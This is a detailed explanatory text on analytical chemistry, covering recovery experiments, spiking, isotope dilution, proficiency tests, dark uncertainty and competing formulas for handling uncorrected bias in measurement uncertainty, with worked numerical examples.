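In an example in the Nordtest handbook, a laboratory spikes six different matrices and finds recoveries of 95, 98, 97, 96, 99 and 96%. AQS BW's *Estimation according to NORDTEST*, a guide from a quality assurance scheme for laboratories in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, explains the calculation step by step, beginning with the uncertainty of the amount added, which depends on the spiking solution and the pipette.

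- The manufacturer certifies the solution's concentration to within 1.2% at 95% confidence. Dividing by 1.96 gives a standard uncertainty of 0.6%.
- The pipette may be off by up to 1% in a constant direction. Any value within that range is equally likely, so the analyst divides by √3 and gets 0.58%.
- The pipette's random variation is 0.5%. Together with the constant part, this gives √(0.58² + 0.5²) = 0.76% for the volume.

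The amount added therefore has a standard uncertainty of √(0.6² + 0.76²), or about 1.0%. The six recoveries deviate from 100% by 5, 2, 3, 4, 1 and 4%, which gives a root-mean-square bias of 3.44%. Combining the two gives u(bias) = √(3.44² + 1.0²) = 3.6%.

All six recoveries are below 100%, with a mean of 96.8%. The average loss of 3.2% accounts for about 85% of the mean squared bias, and variation between matrices accounts for the rest. An error in the spiking solution or the pipette could explain part of the loss, because the same error would affect all six experiments. Testing more matrices would not remove that error.

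A laboratory that has tested six matrices may still receive a sample with a different one. It could avoid this matrix mismatch by spiking every sample it receives, but Thompson and colleagues consider that too expensive in many cases. As a compromise, the laboratory can determine the recovery thoroughly when it validates the method, then spike some of the samples in each routine run and plot the recoveries on a control chart. A recovery outside the chart's limits is a sign that something has changed.

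They advise against using these routine checks as new estimates of the recovery, because the validation study had more time and data. For example, the table of spike sizes shows that a single spike equal to the native amount gives a recovery with a standard uncertainty of 6.7%. An analyst who divided the day's results by that recovery would add this uncertainty to each of them.

### Errors that the subtraction removes

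Subtracting the unspiked result from the spiked result removes the native analyte from the calculation. It also removes any error of the same size in both portions. If dirty glassware adds 5 µg/L of phosphate to each portion, a sample containing 30 µg/L reads 35 µg/L before a 30 µg/L spike and 65 µg/L after it. The recovery is 100%, even though the result for the sample is 17% too high.

Poor selectivity has the same effect. In the common colour test for phosphate, for example, arsenate also produces a blue colour. If arsenate adds 5 µg/L to the apparent phosphate concentration, it adds the same amount before and after the spike. To detect such errors, the laboratory needs a check other than a spike, such as a blank that should read zero, a CRM containing the interfering substance, or a second method that works on a different principle.

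Thorburn Burns and colleagues describe the general case with a straight line, in which the measured concentration is a + b × the true concentration. The constant error is a, and b differs from 1 if there is a proportional error. Suppose a method has a = +5 µg/L and b = 0.9. It gives 23 µg/L for a sample containing 20, 95 for one containing 100, and 50 for one containing 50. A laboratory whose only CRM had a certified value of 50 µg/L would find 100% recovery, because the two errors cancel at that concentration. Thorburn Burns and colleagues therefore warn that 100% recovery from one reference material or one spike does not show that a method is free of systematic error.

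Adding 50 µg/L to the sample that contains 50 µg/L would raise the reading from 50 to 95 µg/L, a recovery of 90%. This recovery correctly measures the proportional error, but if the laboratory divided its original result by 0.90, it would report 55.6 µg/L instead of the correct 50. Spiking at several concentrations would give a better estimate of b but leave the constant error a unknown. Both errors affect a CRM result, so measuring CRMs at two or more concentrations can separate them.

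A constant error can also be a loss. If glassware surfaces permanently bind the first 0.1 µg of analyte, the method measures 0.4 µg in a portion containing 0.5 µg. After a spike of 0.5 µg, it measures 0.9 µg, because the native analyte has already filled the binding sites. The recovery of the spike is therefore 100%, although the method has lost a fifth of the native analyte. The same loss would be easy to see in a matrix blank, where no native analyte has filled the sites. Thompson and colleagues also note that a blank makes it convenient to study the whole range of concentrations.

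A recovery study can miss an error in the laboratory's own standard if the analyst uses the same stock solution to calibrate the instrument and to spike the samples. Suppose the solution is 5% weaker than its label states. The calibration makes every result about 5% too high, but the spike contains 5% less than the analyst believes, so the two errors cancel and the recovery is 100%. Spiking with a solution from another supplier would reveal the discrepancy.

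A spike tests only the steps that come after it. The American standards organisation ASTM (2021) distinguishes three points at which an analyst can add one. A spike added in the field tests the whole process, including preservation and transport of the sample. A spike added in the laboratory tests only the laboratory's work, and one added to the finished extract tests only the steps after extraction. A laboratory that spikes its extracts could therefore report 100% recovery for a method whose solvent leaves half of the analyte in the food.

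The word "recovery" can cause confusion. Thorburn Burns and colleagues recommend keeping it for the yield of an extraction or concentration step, and using "apparent recovery" for the ratio of a calibrated result to the reference value. Suppose an analyst puts the samples and the calibration standards through the same extraction, which extracts 60% of the analyte from each. The yield is 60%, but the apparent recovery is 100% because the calibration corrects for the loss. The 103.6% for river water is an apparent recovery, since an extraction can't yield more analyte than was present.

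### Spiked and native analyte

The main weakness of the experiment is that the spike may come out of the sample more easily than the native analyte. A pesticide that has been in a plant for weeks may have moved into the tissue and partly bonded chemically to the matrix. The analyst adds the spike to the chopped sample shortly before extraction, so a large part of it may still be on the surface. Thompson and colleagues point out that the recovery of the spike will then tend to be higher than that of the native analyte, and results corrected using the spike's recovery will still be too low.

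Suppose the method extracts a fraction f of the native amount N and a fraction g of the spike S. It finds fN before the addition and fN + gS after it. Dividing the difference, gS, by S gives a recovery of g. This doesn't depend on f, the fraction the laboratory wants to know, so the experiment doesn't measure the loss of native analyte.

If an orange contains 1.00 mg/kg of thiabendazole and the solvent extracts 70% of it, the first result is 0.70 mg/kg. If the analyst then adds another 1.00 mg/kg and the solvent extracts 98% of that, the second result is 1.68 mg/kg and the recovery is 98%. Correcting the first result for this recovery gives only 0.71 mg/kg.

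Analysts can make the spike more realistic by matching its chemical form to that of the native analyte. For example, mercury in fish is largely methylmercury, which evaporates more easily during sample preparation than inorganic mercury, so an inorganic spike would understate the loss. Leaving the spiked sample to stand for some hours also helps, because it gives the analyte time to interact with the matrix. Yuan and colleagues went further by soaking whole grain in pesticide and then drying it. It is still hard to prove that any such treatment reproduces what happens in a growing crop.

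For pesticides, the European Commission's *Technical guideline on the evaluation of extraction efficiency of residue analytical methods* (2017) covers when and how to assess whether an extraction procedure is suitable.

### Labelled analyte and internal standards

According to Thompson and colleagues, the best substitute for the native analyte is the same substance with a different isotopic composition, for example with carbon-13 in place of some of the carbon-12. This labelled version behaves almost identically to the native analyte in chemical reactions, but a mass spectrometer can distinguish the two by mass. In isotope dilution, the analyst adds a known amount of the labelled version at the start and measures the ratio of native to labelled analyte at the end.

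Suppose a portion contains 0.80 µg of native analyte and the analyst adds 1.00 µg of the labelled version. If the method loses 40% of both, 0.48 µg and 0.60 µg remain. Their ratio is still 0.80, and multiplying it by the 1.00 µg added gives the original 0.80 µg. The analyst does not need a second portion, and determining recovery within each sample removes the problem of matrix mismatch.

The method works only if the labelled and native analyte mix completely before any losses occur. This is usually easy for traces of metal in organic matter, because strong reagents destroy the matrix and convert all of the metal, native and added, into the same simple ions. The same reagents might destroy a pesticide along with the matrix, so the analyst has to use a milder extraction that may leave bound pesticide behind. If that extraction releases 70% of the native thiabendazole and 98% of the labelled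 version, the ratio gives 0.70 / 0.98 = 0.71 mg/kg, as with the ordinary spike. Labelled substances are also expensive, and for many analytes nobody sells them.

An internal standard is a different substance that is chemically related to the analyte. It is useful when a laboratory measures many analytes in one sample and cannot run a spiking experiment for each, or when the analyte is not available in pure form, as with some new veterinary drug residues. However, its recovery can be higher or lower than the analyte's. If the method recovers 90% of the analyte and 80% of the internal standard, the corrected result will be 12.5% too high. If the recoveries are reversed, it will be 11% too low. With an ordinary spike or a labelled version of the analyte, the analyst at least knows that incomplete mixing is likely to make the corrected result too low.

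### Dividing the recovery into three parts

If the spike may not represent the native analyte, the laboratory should include that doubt in the uncertainty of its recovery. Barwick and Ellison (1999), in *Measurement uncertainty: Approaches to the evaluation of uncertainties associated with recovery*, provide a place for it by treating the recovery for a particular sample as the product of three factors:

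R = R_m × R_s × R_rep

R_m is the mean recovery of the method, measured with a CRM or with spikes. R_s is the factor by which the recovery for this sample differs from that mean because of its matrix or concentration. R_rep is the ratio of the native analyte's recovery to the spike's. Because the factors multiply, the squares of their relative uncertainties add. A laboratory often has no reason to set R_s to a value other than 1, but R_s still has an uncertainty.

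Thompson and colleagues list six sources of uncertainty in a recovery, which fit into the three factors. R_m includes the scatter of the experiment and the uncertainties of the reference value and the amount added. R_s includes differences in matrix and concentration. R_rep includes cases where the spike represents the native analyte poorly.

For example, the six Nordtest recoveries have a mean of 0.968, which is the estimate of R_m. Its relative standard uncertainty is 1.2%, which combines the scatter of the mean with the 1.0% uncertainty of the amount added. The laboratory can use the standard deviation of the recoveries between matrices, 1.5%, as the uncertainty of R_s. Together the two factors give a recovery of 0.968 with a relative uncertainty of 1.9%.

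The six experiments contain no information about R_rep. Suppose the analyst judges that the native analyte could be recovered up to 20% less completely than the spike, and considers every value of R_rep between 0.80 and 1.00 equally likely. The best estimate of R_rep is then 0.90, with a relative standard uncertainty of 6.4%. The overall recovery falls to 0.87 and its relative uncertainty rises to 6.7%. More than 90% of the squared uncertainty now comes from the analyst's judgement about R_rep.

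To replace that judgement with data, the laboratory has to measure native analyte. If it can obtain a CRM in which the analyte is bound as it is in real samples, it can measure the recovery of the certified amount, then spike the same material and measure the recovery of the spike. Recoveries of 0.80 for the certified amount and 0.95 for the spike would give R_rep = 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. A laboratory with one such CRM and many kinds of sample can use the CRM to estimate R_rep and spikes in the other matrices to estimate R_s.

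Barwick and Ellison also discuss extraction profiling, which tracks how the analyte leaves the sample as extraction continues. For example, three successive extractions of the same portion might release 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 mg/kg, each half as much as the one before. If this pattern continues, the total is 0.80 mg/kg, so the first extraction recovered 50%. The analyst can do this with native analyte and without knowing the true concentration. However, the extrapolation covers only the analyte that the solvent can eventually remove. If the sample contains another 0.20 mg/kg that is bound too firmly for the solvent to remove, the three extractions will give the same results.

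For analyte of that kind, Thompson and colleagues say that no valid correction is possible, because the recovery experiment does not represent it. But they also want a laboratory that suspects incomplete extraction to estimate the resulting bias and its uncertainty. These positions are compatible if the laboratory has independent evidence of how much analyte remains unextracted, for example from a harsher extraction or a CRM; without such evidence, any value for R_rep is a guess.

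## Proficiency tests and comparisons between laboratories

A laboratory that cannot buy a suitable CRM and does not trust its spikes can still compare itself with other laboratories. In a proficiency test, a provider sends portions of the same material to many laboratories. Each laboratory learns how far its result was from the assigned value, which is the provider's best estimate of the true value. The material can be a real contaminated food or sediment, so the test can include native analyte that a spike would not represent.

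### How a round works

Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, set out the steps of a round. The provider prepares a material similar to the laboratories' usual samples, divides it into portions and checks that the portions are nearly identical. Each laboratory analyses its portion with its own routine method, without knowing the assigned value, and reports a result by a deadline. It cannot correct or withdraw the result later, because the test is meant to cover calculation and reporting as well as the chemistry. The provider then converts each result x into a score:

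z = (x − x_a) / σ_p

Here x_a is the assigned value and σ_p is the standard deviation that the provider considers good enough for the purpose, preferably fixed in advance. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score below −3 or above 3 means the laboratory should look for the cause.

A satisfactory score does not rule out a bias. If σ_p is 10% of the assigned value, a laboratory whose results are always 8% too low will score about −0.8 in every round and never receive a warning. To estimate its bias, the laboratory has to use the signed percentage differences from the assigned values.

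Analysts may also treat the test sample better than a customer's sample. Laboratories show their scores to customers and accreditation assessors, so analysts are under pressure to excel in the test. Thompson, Ellison and Wood say that providers can rarely detect the special treatment. Occasionally the material arrives disguised as an ordinary customer's sample, which avoids the problem.

### The assigned value and its uncertainty

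A provider can use a CRM as the test material, or have a reference laboratory measure the test material with a very accurate method. Either way, the assigned value does not depend on the participants' results. But CRMs are expensive and rarely available in large amounts, and participants may recognise one and look up its certified value.

A second option is formulation, in which the provider adds a known amount of analyte to a material that contains none. This works well for liquids. In a solid, the added analyte, like a spike, may be too easy to extract.

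Most providers use the consensus of the participants as the assigned value, because it costs nothing extra. They prefer the median or a robust mean, because a few gross errors could shift the plain mean. They also plot the results, because two separate peaks may mean that two groups of laboratories used methods with different biases. If a provider has independent evidence that one peak is correct, it can use that one. If not, Thompson, Ellison and Wood advise issuing no scores for the round.

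The standard uncertainty of a consensus value follows from the spread of the laboratories' results:

u(Cref) = s_R / √(number of laboratories)

Here s_R is the standard deviation between laboratories. If 25 laboratories have an s_R of 6.6%, the consensus has a standard uncertainty of 1.32%. For robust averages, ISO 13528, the standard on statistics for proficiency tests, multiplies this by 1.25 (Eurachem, 2024), which gives 1.65% in this example. The factor is about right for the median, which is 1.25 times as uncertain as the mean when results are normally distributed. It is larger than necessary for robust means that make fuller use of the data.

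A round with few participants gives a poor reference value. Thompson, Ellison and Wood want providers to issue scores without a warning only if u(Cref)² is at most a tenth of σ_p². If the standard deviation of the laboratories' results is about σ_p, the round needs at least ten participants under the simple formula and sixteen with the factor of 1.25.

### An uncertainty from three rounds

*Handbok för beräkning av mätosäkerhet vid miljölaboratorier* (Magnusson, Näykki and colleagues, 2017), the Swedish edition of the Nordtest handbook, shows how a laboratory can estimate uncertainty from the results of comparisons between laboratories. In its example, a laboratory took part in three rounds for the biochemical oxygen demand of waste water.

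| Round | Difference from assigned value | u(Cref) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.5% | 1.50% |
| 2 | −4.1% | 1.32% |
| 3 | +2.3% | 2.25% |

The calculation is the same as for several CRMs, but with assigned values in place of certified values. The root-mean-square bias is 3.76% and the average u(Cref) is 1.69%, so u(bias) is √(3.76² + 1.69²) = 4.12%. The within-laboratory reproducibility, u(Rw), is 2.6%. The combined standard uncertainty is therefore √(2.6² + 4.12²) = 4.87%, and the expanded uncertainty is 9.7%. u(bias)² accounts for more than 70% of the sum under the root in the combined uncertainty.

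This makes bias look like the laboratory's main problem, but much of the 4.12% is not bias. The laboratory reported one result per round, and the difference D between a single result and the assigned value has three parts:

D = b + e − r

Here b is the bias, e is the random error of that one result and r is the error of the assigned value. If the errors are independent, the average of D² over many rounds is

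b² + u(Rw)² + u(Cref)²

The root-mean-square bias therefore already contains the laboratory's scatter and the uncertainty of the assigned values. The Nordtest calculation adds u(Cref)² again to obtain u(bias), then adds u(Rw)² again to obtain the combined uncertainty. On average the result is

u_c² = b² + 2u(Rw)² + 2u(Cref)²

A laboratory with no bias but the same u(Rw) and u(Cref) as in the example would typically have a root-mean-square bias of √(2.6² + 1.69²) = 3.1% and a combined standard uncertainty of 4.4%, although its results scatter around the true value by only 2.6%. This overestimate is much smaller when the laboratory analyses a CRM many times, because averaging removes most of the laboratory's scatter from the measured bias.

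Subtracting the two contributions from the observed value gives an idea of what remains for the bias:

√(3.76² − 2.6² − 1.69²) = 2.1%

Using 2.1% instead of 4.12% would reduce the expanded uncertainty from 9.7% to 6.7%. The mean of the three signed differences is only +0.9%. The two figures need not agree, because biases of opposite sign for different waste waters would cancel in the mean.

Three rounds are too few to say whether that is happening. An unbiased laboratory with these uncertainties would find a root-mean-square bias between 0.8% and 5.5% in 95% of cases, so 3.76% is unremarkable. Whenever the observed value is below 3.1%, the subtraction gives a negative number under the root. The subtraction is useful for showing the double counting, but it is too unreliable for correcting a reported uncertainty.

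The signed mean has a standard uncertainty of 3.1% / √3 = 1.8%, so the average bias could plausibly lie between −2.7% and +4.5%. That range includes both zero and the bias of +4.3% in the handbook's CRM data for oxygen demand.

Magnusson and colleagues want a laboratory to take part in at least six rounds. Six rounds would narrow the 95% range of the root-mean-square bias for an unbiased laboratory to between 1.4% and 4.8%, and reduce the standard uncertainty of the signed mean to 1.3%. Schemes normally run two to ten rounds a year, so six rounds take about seven months to three years.

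More rounds make the root-mean-square bias steadier but do not remove the double counting. After a hundred rounds, the unbiased laboratory would still find a root-mean-square bias of about 3.1%. Its signed mean would approach zero, which is why the arsenic laboratory could establish an average loss from 22 sediments analysed only once each.

If the material is stable, a laboratory can also keep what is left and analyse it again on other days. Ten analyses per material would reduce the contribution of the laboratory's own scatter from 2.6% to 0.8%. An unbiased laboratory would then typically find a root-mean-square bias of 1.9% instead of 3.1%, and most of the 1.9% would come from the assigned values.

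### A bias that all participants share

A proficiency test can also make the bias look too small. If every participant uses a solvent that leaves 15% of a pesticide in the food, the consensus will be 15% too low, and a laboratory with the same loss will find no bias. u(Cref) does not include this shared error, because it depends only on the number of laboratories and how much their results differ. Adding more laboratories with the same loss makes u(Cref) smaller without correcting the consensus.

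In one Japanese proficiency test, 71 laboratories measured the pesticides diazinon, fenitrothion, malathion and etofenprox in powdered wheat, and the organiser measured the same material by isotope dilution. The participants' consensus values were lower than the organiser's because their sample preparation did not recover all of the pesticide. The consensus values could be even further below the true values, since isotope dilution can also miss firmly bound residue.

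A test with 70 participants found a similar pattern for hexachlorobenzene and three forms of hexachlorocyclohexane in ginseng. The consensus values were 2.7% to 14.1% below reference values obtained by isotope dilution. The reference values had expanded uncertainties of 6% to 8%, so the smallest difference is within the uncertainty, but the largest is hard to explain by chance. If the laboratories' results scattered by 20%, the consensus would have a standard uncertainty of 3%, even with the factor of 1.25. Combining this with the standard uncertainty of the least certain reference value gives 5.2%, and the largest difference is 2.7 times that.

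In the worst case, a laboratory that recovered all of the analyte would have obtained a result 16% above the consensus. If it trusted the assigned value and divided its results by 1.16, they would become too low, as if it had lost some of the analyte.

Thompson, Ellison and Wood consider such cases rare. In their experience, consensus values are usually very close to reliable reference values, and a bias shared by all participants goes unnoticed mainly in small groups that use the same method. The wheat and ginseng tests were not small, though. Laboratories can use different instruments and still share the step most likely to cause a bias, which for pesticides is often the extraction. Their agreement is better evidence against a bias if their methods differ in that step. Similarly, agreement between AI evaluators' scores is weaker evidence against a bias if they used similar scaffolds.

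The risk is smaller for an operationally defined measurand, such as oxygen demand in a standard test, because the prescribed procedure cannot itself cause bias. Thompson, Ellison and Wood recommend a consensus of expert laboratories as particularly valuable for such quantities.

For a total amount, the remedy is an independent reference value. ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022) includes a comparison with such a value, and Eurachem tells participants that a significant difference between their average and a reference value may indicate a bias in some or all of the methods. The Hatano Research Institute in Japan, which runs tests for food inspection laboratories, had used consensus values in one of its pesticide programmes. *Comparison of Assigned Values from Participants' Results, Spiked Concentrations of Test Samples* (2017) compares these values with the amounts added and with results from isotope dilution.

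A participant can check the provider's report for how the assigned value was set. If it is a consensus value, a difference near zero shows that the laboratory agrees with the others. Only separate evidence about the method can show that their results are correct.

### Dark uncertainty

Comparisons between laboratories also test whether laboratories state realistic uncertainties. If they do, their results for one material should differ by about as much as those uncertainties imply. Thompson and Ellison (2011), in *Dark uncertainty*, used data from routine analysis and international comparisons to compare standard uncertainties with reproducibility standard deviations for a range of analytical methods. The standard uncertainties, calculated by combining the known sources of error as described in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, were generally much smaller than the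 spread between laboratories. The missing uncertainty is "dark" because it affects the results but does not appear in the laboratory's calculation.

A technical brief by Thompson and Ellison (2012), also called *Dark uncertainty*, describes a European comparison in which laboratories measured lead in tuna and reported uncertainties with their results. Based on those uncertainties, the standard deviation between laboratories should have been 0.031 mg/kg. The observed value, with outliers discounted, was 0.122 mg/kg, about four times as large. The stated uncertainties therefore explained only about 6% of the observed variance.

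The gap is usually smaller than that. In a study cited in the brief, the reproducibility standard deviation tended to be 1.5 to 2 times the uncertainty calculated by adding up known sources. Because uncertainties combine as squares, a factor of 1.5 means the missing component is 1.1 times as large as the calculated uncertainty, and a factor of 2 means it is 1.7 times as large.

A laboratory measuring pesticide in food can greatly underestimate its uncertainty. The analyst calculates the result from the mass of the food, the volume of the extract, the concentration of a standard and two instrument signals, whose uncertainties combine to only 1.5% to 2%. Repeat measurements of spiked food might scatter by 5% to 15%, so the analyst might settle on an uncertainty of 10%. But the equation has no term for pesticide that stays in the food, evaporates or breaks down, and these losses can cause very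 large biases. The analyst can easily add a term for recovery, but its uncertainty is hard to establish.

Thompson and Ellison's brief also notes that analysts tend to estimate scatter with finely ground, well-mixed materials that are easier to analyse than real samples, which can make the stated uncertainty too small. A laboratory may fear losing customers to competitors who state smaller uncertainties. In one study of proficiency tests, laboratories that had based their stated uncertainty on short-term repeatability alone were the most likely to have errors far larger than that uncertainty. As a rough check for food analysis, the brief suggests that a laboratory should be suspicious of a standard uncertainty below about twice its short-term standard deviation, because the standard deviation between laboratories is usually about that large.

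A laboratory's own bias is probably part of what its uncertainty estimate leaves out. One laboratory may consistently lose 5% of the lead, and another may have a calibration that reads 8% high. These errors are constant within each laboratory but differ between laboratories, so they appear as scatter when the results are compared. The comparison does not reveal a loss common to all the laboratories.

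The oxygen demand laboratory's three rounds show no sign of dark uncertainty. Its differences of 4.5%, 4.1% and 2.3% would all lie within an expanded uncertainty of 5.2%, calculated from u(Rw) alone. With only three results, however, a moderate underestimate of the uncertainty could easily go unnoticed.

### Using the spread between laboratories as the uncertainty

If the spread between laboratories captures errors that a laboratory cannot see in its own data, the laboratory could use that spread as its uncertainty. The best source for it is a collaborative trial, in which many laboratories analyse the same materials with the same written method. In a proficiency test, by contrast, they normally choose their own. The trial separates the scatter into two parts:

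s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The repeatability standard deviation, s_r, measures the scatter of repeats within a laboratory over a short time, and s_L measures the spread of the laboratories' biases. If s_r is 3% and s_L is 4%, the reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, is 5%. A laboratory that adopts s_R as its standard uncertainty has an expanded uncertainty of 10%.

ISO 21748, *Guidance for the use of repeatability, reproducibility and trueness estimates* (2017), sets conditions for doing so. The laboratory must first check its own bias and precision, to confirm that it carries out the method about as well as the laboratories in the trial. It must then identify any influence that the trial did not adequately cover and add an uncertainty component for it. For example, the trial may have used dried, ground soil, while the laboratory receives wet, stony soil that it must subsample and dry. Its samples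 may also be of a different type, or have concentrations at which the method's results vary more.

The uncertainty also includes a component for the method's bias as estimated in the trial. In simplified form the expression is

u² = s_R² + u(δ)² + Σu_i²

Here u(δ) is the uncertainty of the estimated method bias, and each u_i is the uncertainty from an effect that the trial did not cover. If all these terms are negligible, s_R can serve as the whole uncertainty.

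A laboratory with a bias of −8% would just pass the check on bias. If laboratories like those in the trial each analysed a CRM nine times within a short period, their means would differ from the certified value with a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²/9) = 4.1%, even if the certified value were exact. A difference of up to about 8% is therefore normal for this method.

That laboratory could then report an expanded uncertainty of 10%, but the interval would not cover the true value 95% of the time. If its results are on average 8% too low, with a standard deviation of 3%, about one in four will be more than 10% below the true value. The 95% applies to a laboratory picked at random from the trial's population, but a customer who sends every sample to the same laboratory gets the same bias each time. It would be better for that customer if the laboratory used its CRM result to find and remove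 the cause of the bias, or to correct for the bias.

The trial's s_R also does not include the bias caused by a fault in the written method, such as a solvent that extracts too little, because every participant follows the same method. ISO 21748 assumes that laboratories have already corrected any known systematic effect that is not negligible, or removed its cause. It therefore relies on someone having compared the method with an independent reference value.

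## The figure entered for a bias that is left uncorrected

A laboratory that finds a significant bias and does not correct for it has to allow for it in the uncertainty. Bettencourt da Silva notes that chemists have proposed several formulas for this, none of which is generally accepted. The choice of formula can nearly double the reported uncertainty.

Suppose a laboratory measures 100 µg/kg of a contaminant in a food. Its recovery study gave R = 0.90 with a standard uncertainty u_R of 0.03, and the other sources of uncertainty together amount to 4% of the result. The recovery differs from 1 by 0.10 / 0.03 = 3.3 standard uncertainties, which exceeds the critical value of about 2, so the loss is significant.

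### Four cases

Thompson and colleagues distinguish four cases by what the laboratory does with R:

- R does not differ significantly from 1, and the laboratory makes no correction.
- R differs significantly from 1, and the laboratory corrects its results.
- R differs significantly from 1, but the laboratory does not correct, for example because a regulation forbids it.
- The method is empirical, so R is 1 and u_R is zero by definition.

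If the laboratory corrects for the bias, it reports 100 / 0.90 = 111 µg/kg. The relative standard uncertainty is √(0.04² + (0.03/0.90)²) = 5.2%, which gives 111 ± 12 µg/kg.

For the uncorrected result, 4% corresponds to only ±8 µg/kg, a smaller uncertainty than the corrected result has. This is right for an empirical method, but for the total amount, the interval from 92 to 108 µg/kg does not contain the best estimate of 111 µg/kg. One argument against correction is that the larger uncertainty of corrected results could make a bad impression on people unfamiliar with the problems of analysis, and so weaken the standing of science in law enforcement. Thompson and colleagues reply that correction only appears to make the measurement less reliable.

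Now suppose the recovery had been 0.95 with the same u_R. The difference from 1 would be 1.7 standard uncertainties, so the laboratory would report 100 µg/kg without correction. It would still have to include u_R, because it is in effect dividing by a recovery of 1 without being certain that the recovery is exactly 1. The expanded uncertainty would be 2 × √(4² + 3²) = 10 µg/kg instead of 8. Thompson and colleagues also warn against counting u_R twice, since the laboratory's long-term scatter may already include some of the variation in recovery.

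The significance test makes the reported value jump at the threshold. With a measured recovery of 0.945, the laboratory would report 100 ± 10 µg/kg. With 0.935, it would correct the result and report 107 ± 11 µg/kg. The two recoveries differ by only a third of u_R, so the value the customer receives could easily depend on chance.

### Formulas for a loss that stays in the result

Thompson and colleagues describe two ways to handle the third case. The simpler is to add the missing amount to the expanded uncertainty:

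U = U_c + (c/R − c)

Here c is the uncorrected result and U_c is the expanded uncertainty calculated as if there were no bias. In the example U_c is 10 µg/kg, including the contribution of u_R, and the missing amount is 11 µg/kg, so the laboratory reports 100 ± 21 µg/kg. This formula treats the bias as a known, fixed shift but extends the interval equally in both directions, even though a loss of analyte can only make the result too low.

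The other way applies when an analyst judges that the bias does not matter in normal use. The laboratory replaces u_R with (1 − R)/t, where t is the critical value of the significance test. This is the uncertainty at which the recovery would just have passed the test. With t = 2, it is 0.10 / 2 = 0.05, and the laboratory reports 100 ± 13 µg/kg, or 100 ± 14 µg/kg if it first divides the 0.05 by R.

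This second method avoids the jump at the threshold, but its interval is narrow and only just includes the corrected result of 111 µg/kg. If that result and its uncertainty are right, there is roughly a one in three chance that the true value lies above the interval, whereas a 95% interval should miss the true value one time in twenty.

In the Nordtest handbook, Magnusson and colleagues include the squared bias in u(bias). In the example, u(bias) is √(10² + 3²) = 10.4%. Combining this with the other 4% gives 11.2%, so the laboratory reports 100 ± 22 µg/kg.

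The main reason ±13 and ±22 differ is the weight each formula gives the 10% bias. The Nordtest formula counts it as one standard uncertainty, while the formula with t counts it as two, of 5% each. The Nordtest treatment suits a bias that varies from sample to sample and is as likely to be positive as negative, because 10% is then a typical deviation. If the method loses 10% every time, the true value will rarely lie in the lower half of the interval.

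Bettencourt da Silva gives a similar formula, based on the mean squared error:

u_R = R × √((R − 1)² + (s/(c̄√n))² + (u(C)/C)²)

The last two terms are the scatter of the recovery study and the uncertainty of its reference value C. The study's n analyses have mean c̄ and standard deviation s. For the example, the formula gives 0.095, and the laboratory reports 100 ± 21 µg/kg. If the laboratory has several reference materials, it uses the root-mean-square bias, as in the Nordtest handbook, or the largest deviation to be more cautious.

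The table compares these results with those for the orange that contains 1.00 mg/kg of thiabendazole, of which the method finds 0.70 mg/kg. The other uncertainties are the same as in the first example.

| Treatment | R = 0.90, in µg/kg | R = 0.70, in mg/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and u_R ignored | 100 ± 8 | 0.70 ± 0.06 |
| Result corrected | 111 ± 12 | 1.00 ± 0.12 |
| Missing amount added to U | 100 ± 21 | 0.70 ± 0.37 |
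| (1 − R)/t used as u_R | 100 ± 13 or 14 | 0.70 ± 0.22 or 0.31 |
| Nordtest squared bias | 100 ± 22 | 0.70 ± 0.43 |
| Mean squared error, 2026 guide | 100 ± 21 | 0.70 ± 0.30 |

The formulas differ more for the orange because its loss is larger. The missing 0.30 mg/kg is 30% of the true value but 43% of the reported result, so a laboratory that enters 1 − R as a percentage of its result understates the loss. If (1 − R)/t is used without adjustment, the upper end of the interval is 0.92 mg/kg, which is below the true value of 1.00 mg/kg.

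The formula in the 2026 guide makes the allowance even smaller, because the factor R in front of the square root reduces 30% to 21%. The upper end of the interval is then almost exactly 1.00 mg/kg, so the true value has about an even chance of lying above the interval. If the laboratory divides u_R by R before combining it with the scatter, as it would for a corrected result, the factor cancels and the uncertainty is ±0.43 mg/kg, the same as with the Nordtest formula.

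Thompson and colleagues say that a recovery of about 70% adds a standard uncertainty of close to 20% of the result. Both of their methods give 21%. One halves the missing amount, which is 43% of the result, and the other divides (1 − 0.70)/2 = 0.15 by 0.70. Thompson and colleagues conclude that a laboratory reporting a total amount will mislead the customer unless it corrects for the recovery or states a substantially larger uncertainty.

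### Drawbacks of enlarging the uncertainty

Bettencourt da Silva lists four drawbacks of enlarging the uncertainty instead of correcting. It fits poorly with the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which strongly recommends correcting for known, significant systematic effects. The interval is generally not centred on the best estimate. In the first example, it is centred on 100 µg/kg, but the best estimate is 111 µg/kg. The standard uncertainty can be much larger than that of a corrected result, and is about twice as large with the Nordtest formula (11.2 against 5.8 µg/kg). Finally, an uncorrected bias can seriously affect decisions about whether a product complies with a limit.

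The effect on compliance depends on how the authority uses the uncertainty. The European Commission's *Report on the relationship between analytical results, measurement uncertainty, recovery factors* recommends that food inspectors subtract the expanded uncertainty from the result and treat a maximum level as exceeded only if the remainder is above it. This protects the producer from a false accusation.

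Suppose the limit in the first example is 90 µg/kg. The corrected result minus its uncertainty is 99 µg/kg, so the food fails. With the Nordtest formula, the uncorrected result minus its uncertainty is 78 µg/kg, so the inspector takes no action. The uncorrected result would lead to action only if the food contained at least about 129 µg/kg, compared with about 100 µg/kg for the corrected result. The producer benefits because the method loses part of the contaminant and the laboratory has widened the uncertainty in both directions to allow for this loss. Bettencourt da Silva therefore warns that an uncorrected bias may require a different decision rule.

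The European Commission illustrates the effect of correction with aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by mould. The limit in nuts was 4 µg/kg. Two countries analyse the same consignment with a recovery of 70% and obtain 3.5 µg/kg. One reports this value and accepts the nuts, while the other corrects it for recovery to 5 µg/kg and may reject them.

The second country would still accept the nuts if it subtracted the uncertainty from the result. The Commission gives ±44% as a reasonable expanded uncertainty at such low concentrations, and subtracting it leaves 2.8 µg/kg. A result would have to be above 7.1 µg/kg to exceed the limit after subtraction. Nuts containing 7.1 µg/kg reach this level if the laboratory corrects for the bias, but without the correction they would need to contain 10.2 µg/kg, more than two and a half times the limit. European legislation of 2003 on aflatoxins and patulin,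 another mould poison, required inspectors to use the corrected result.

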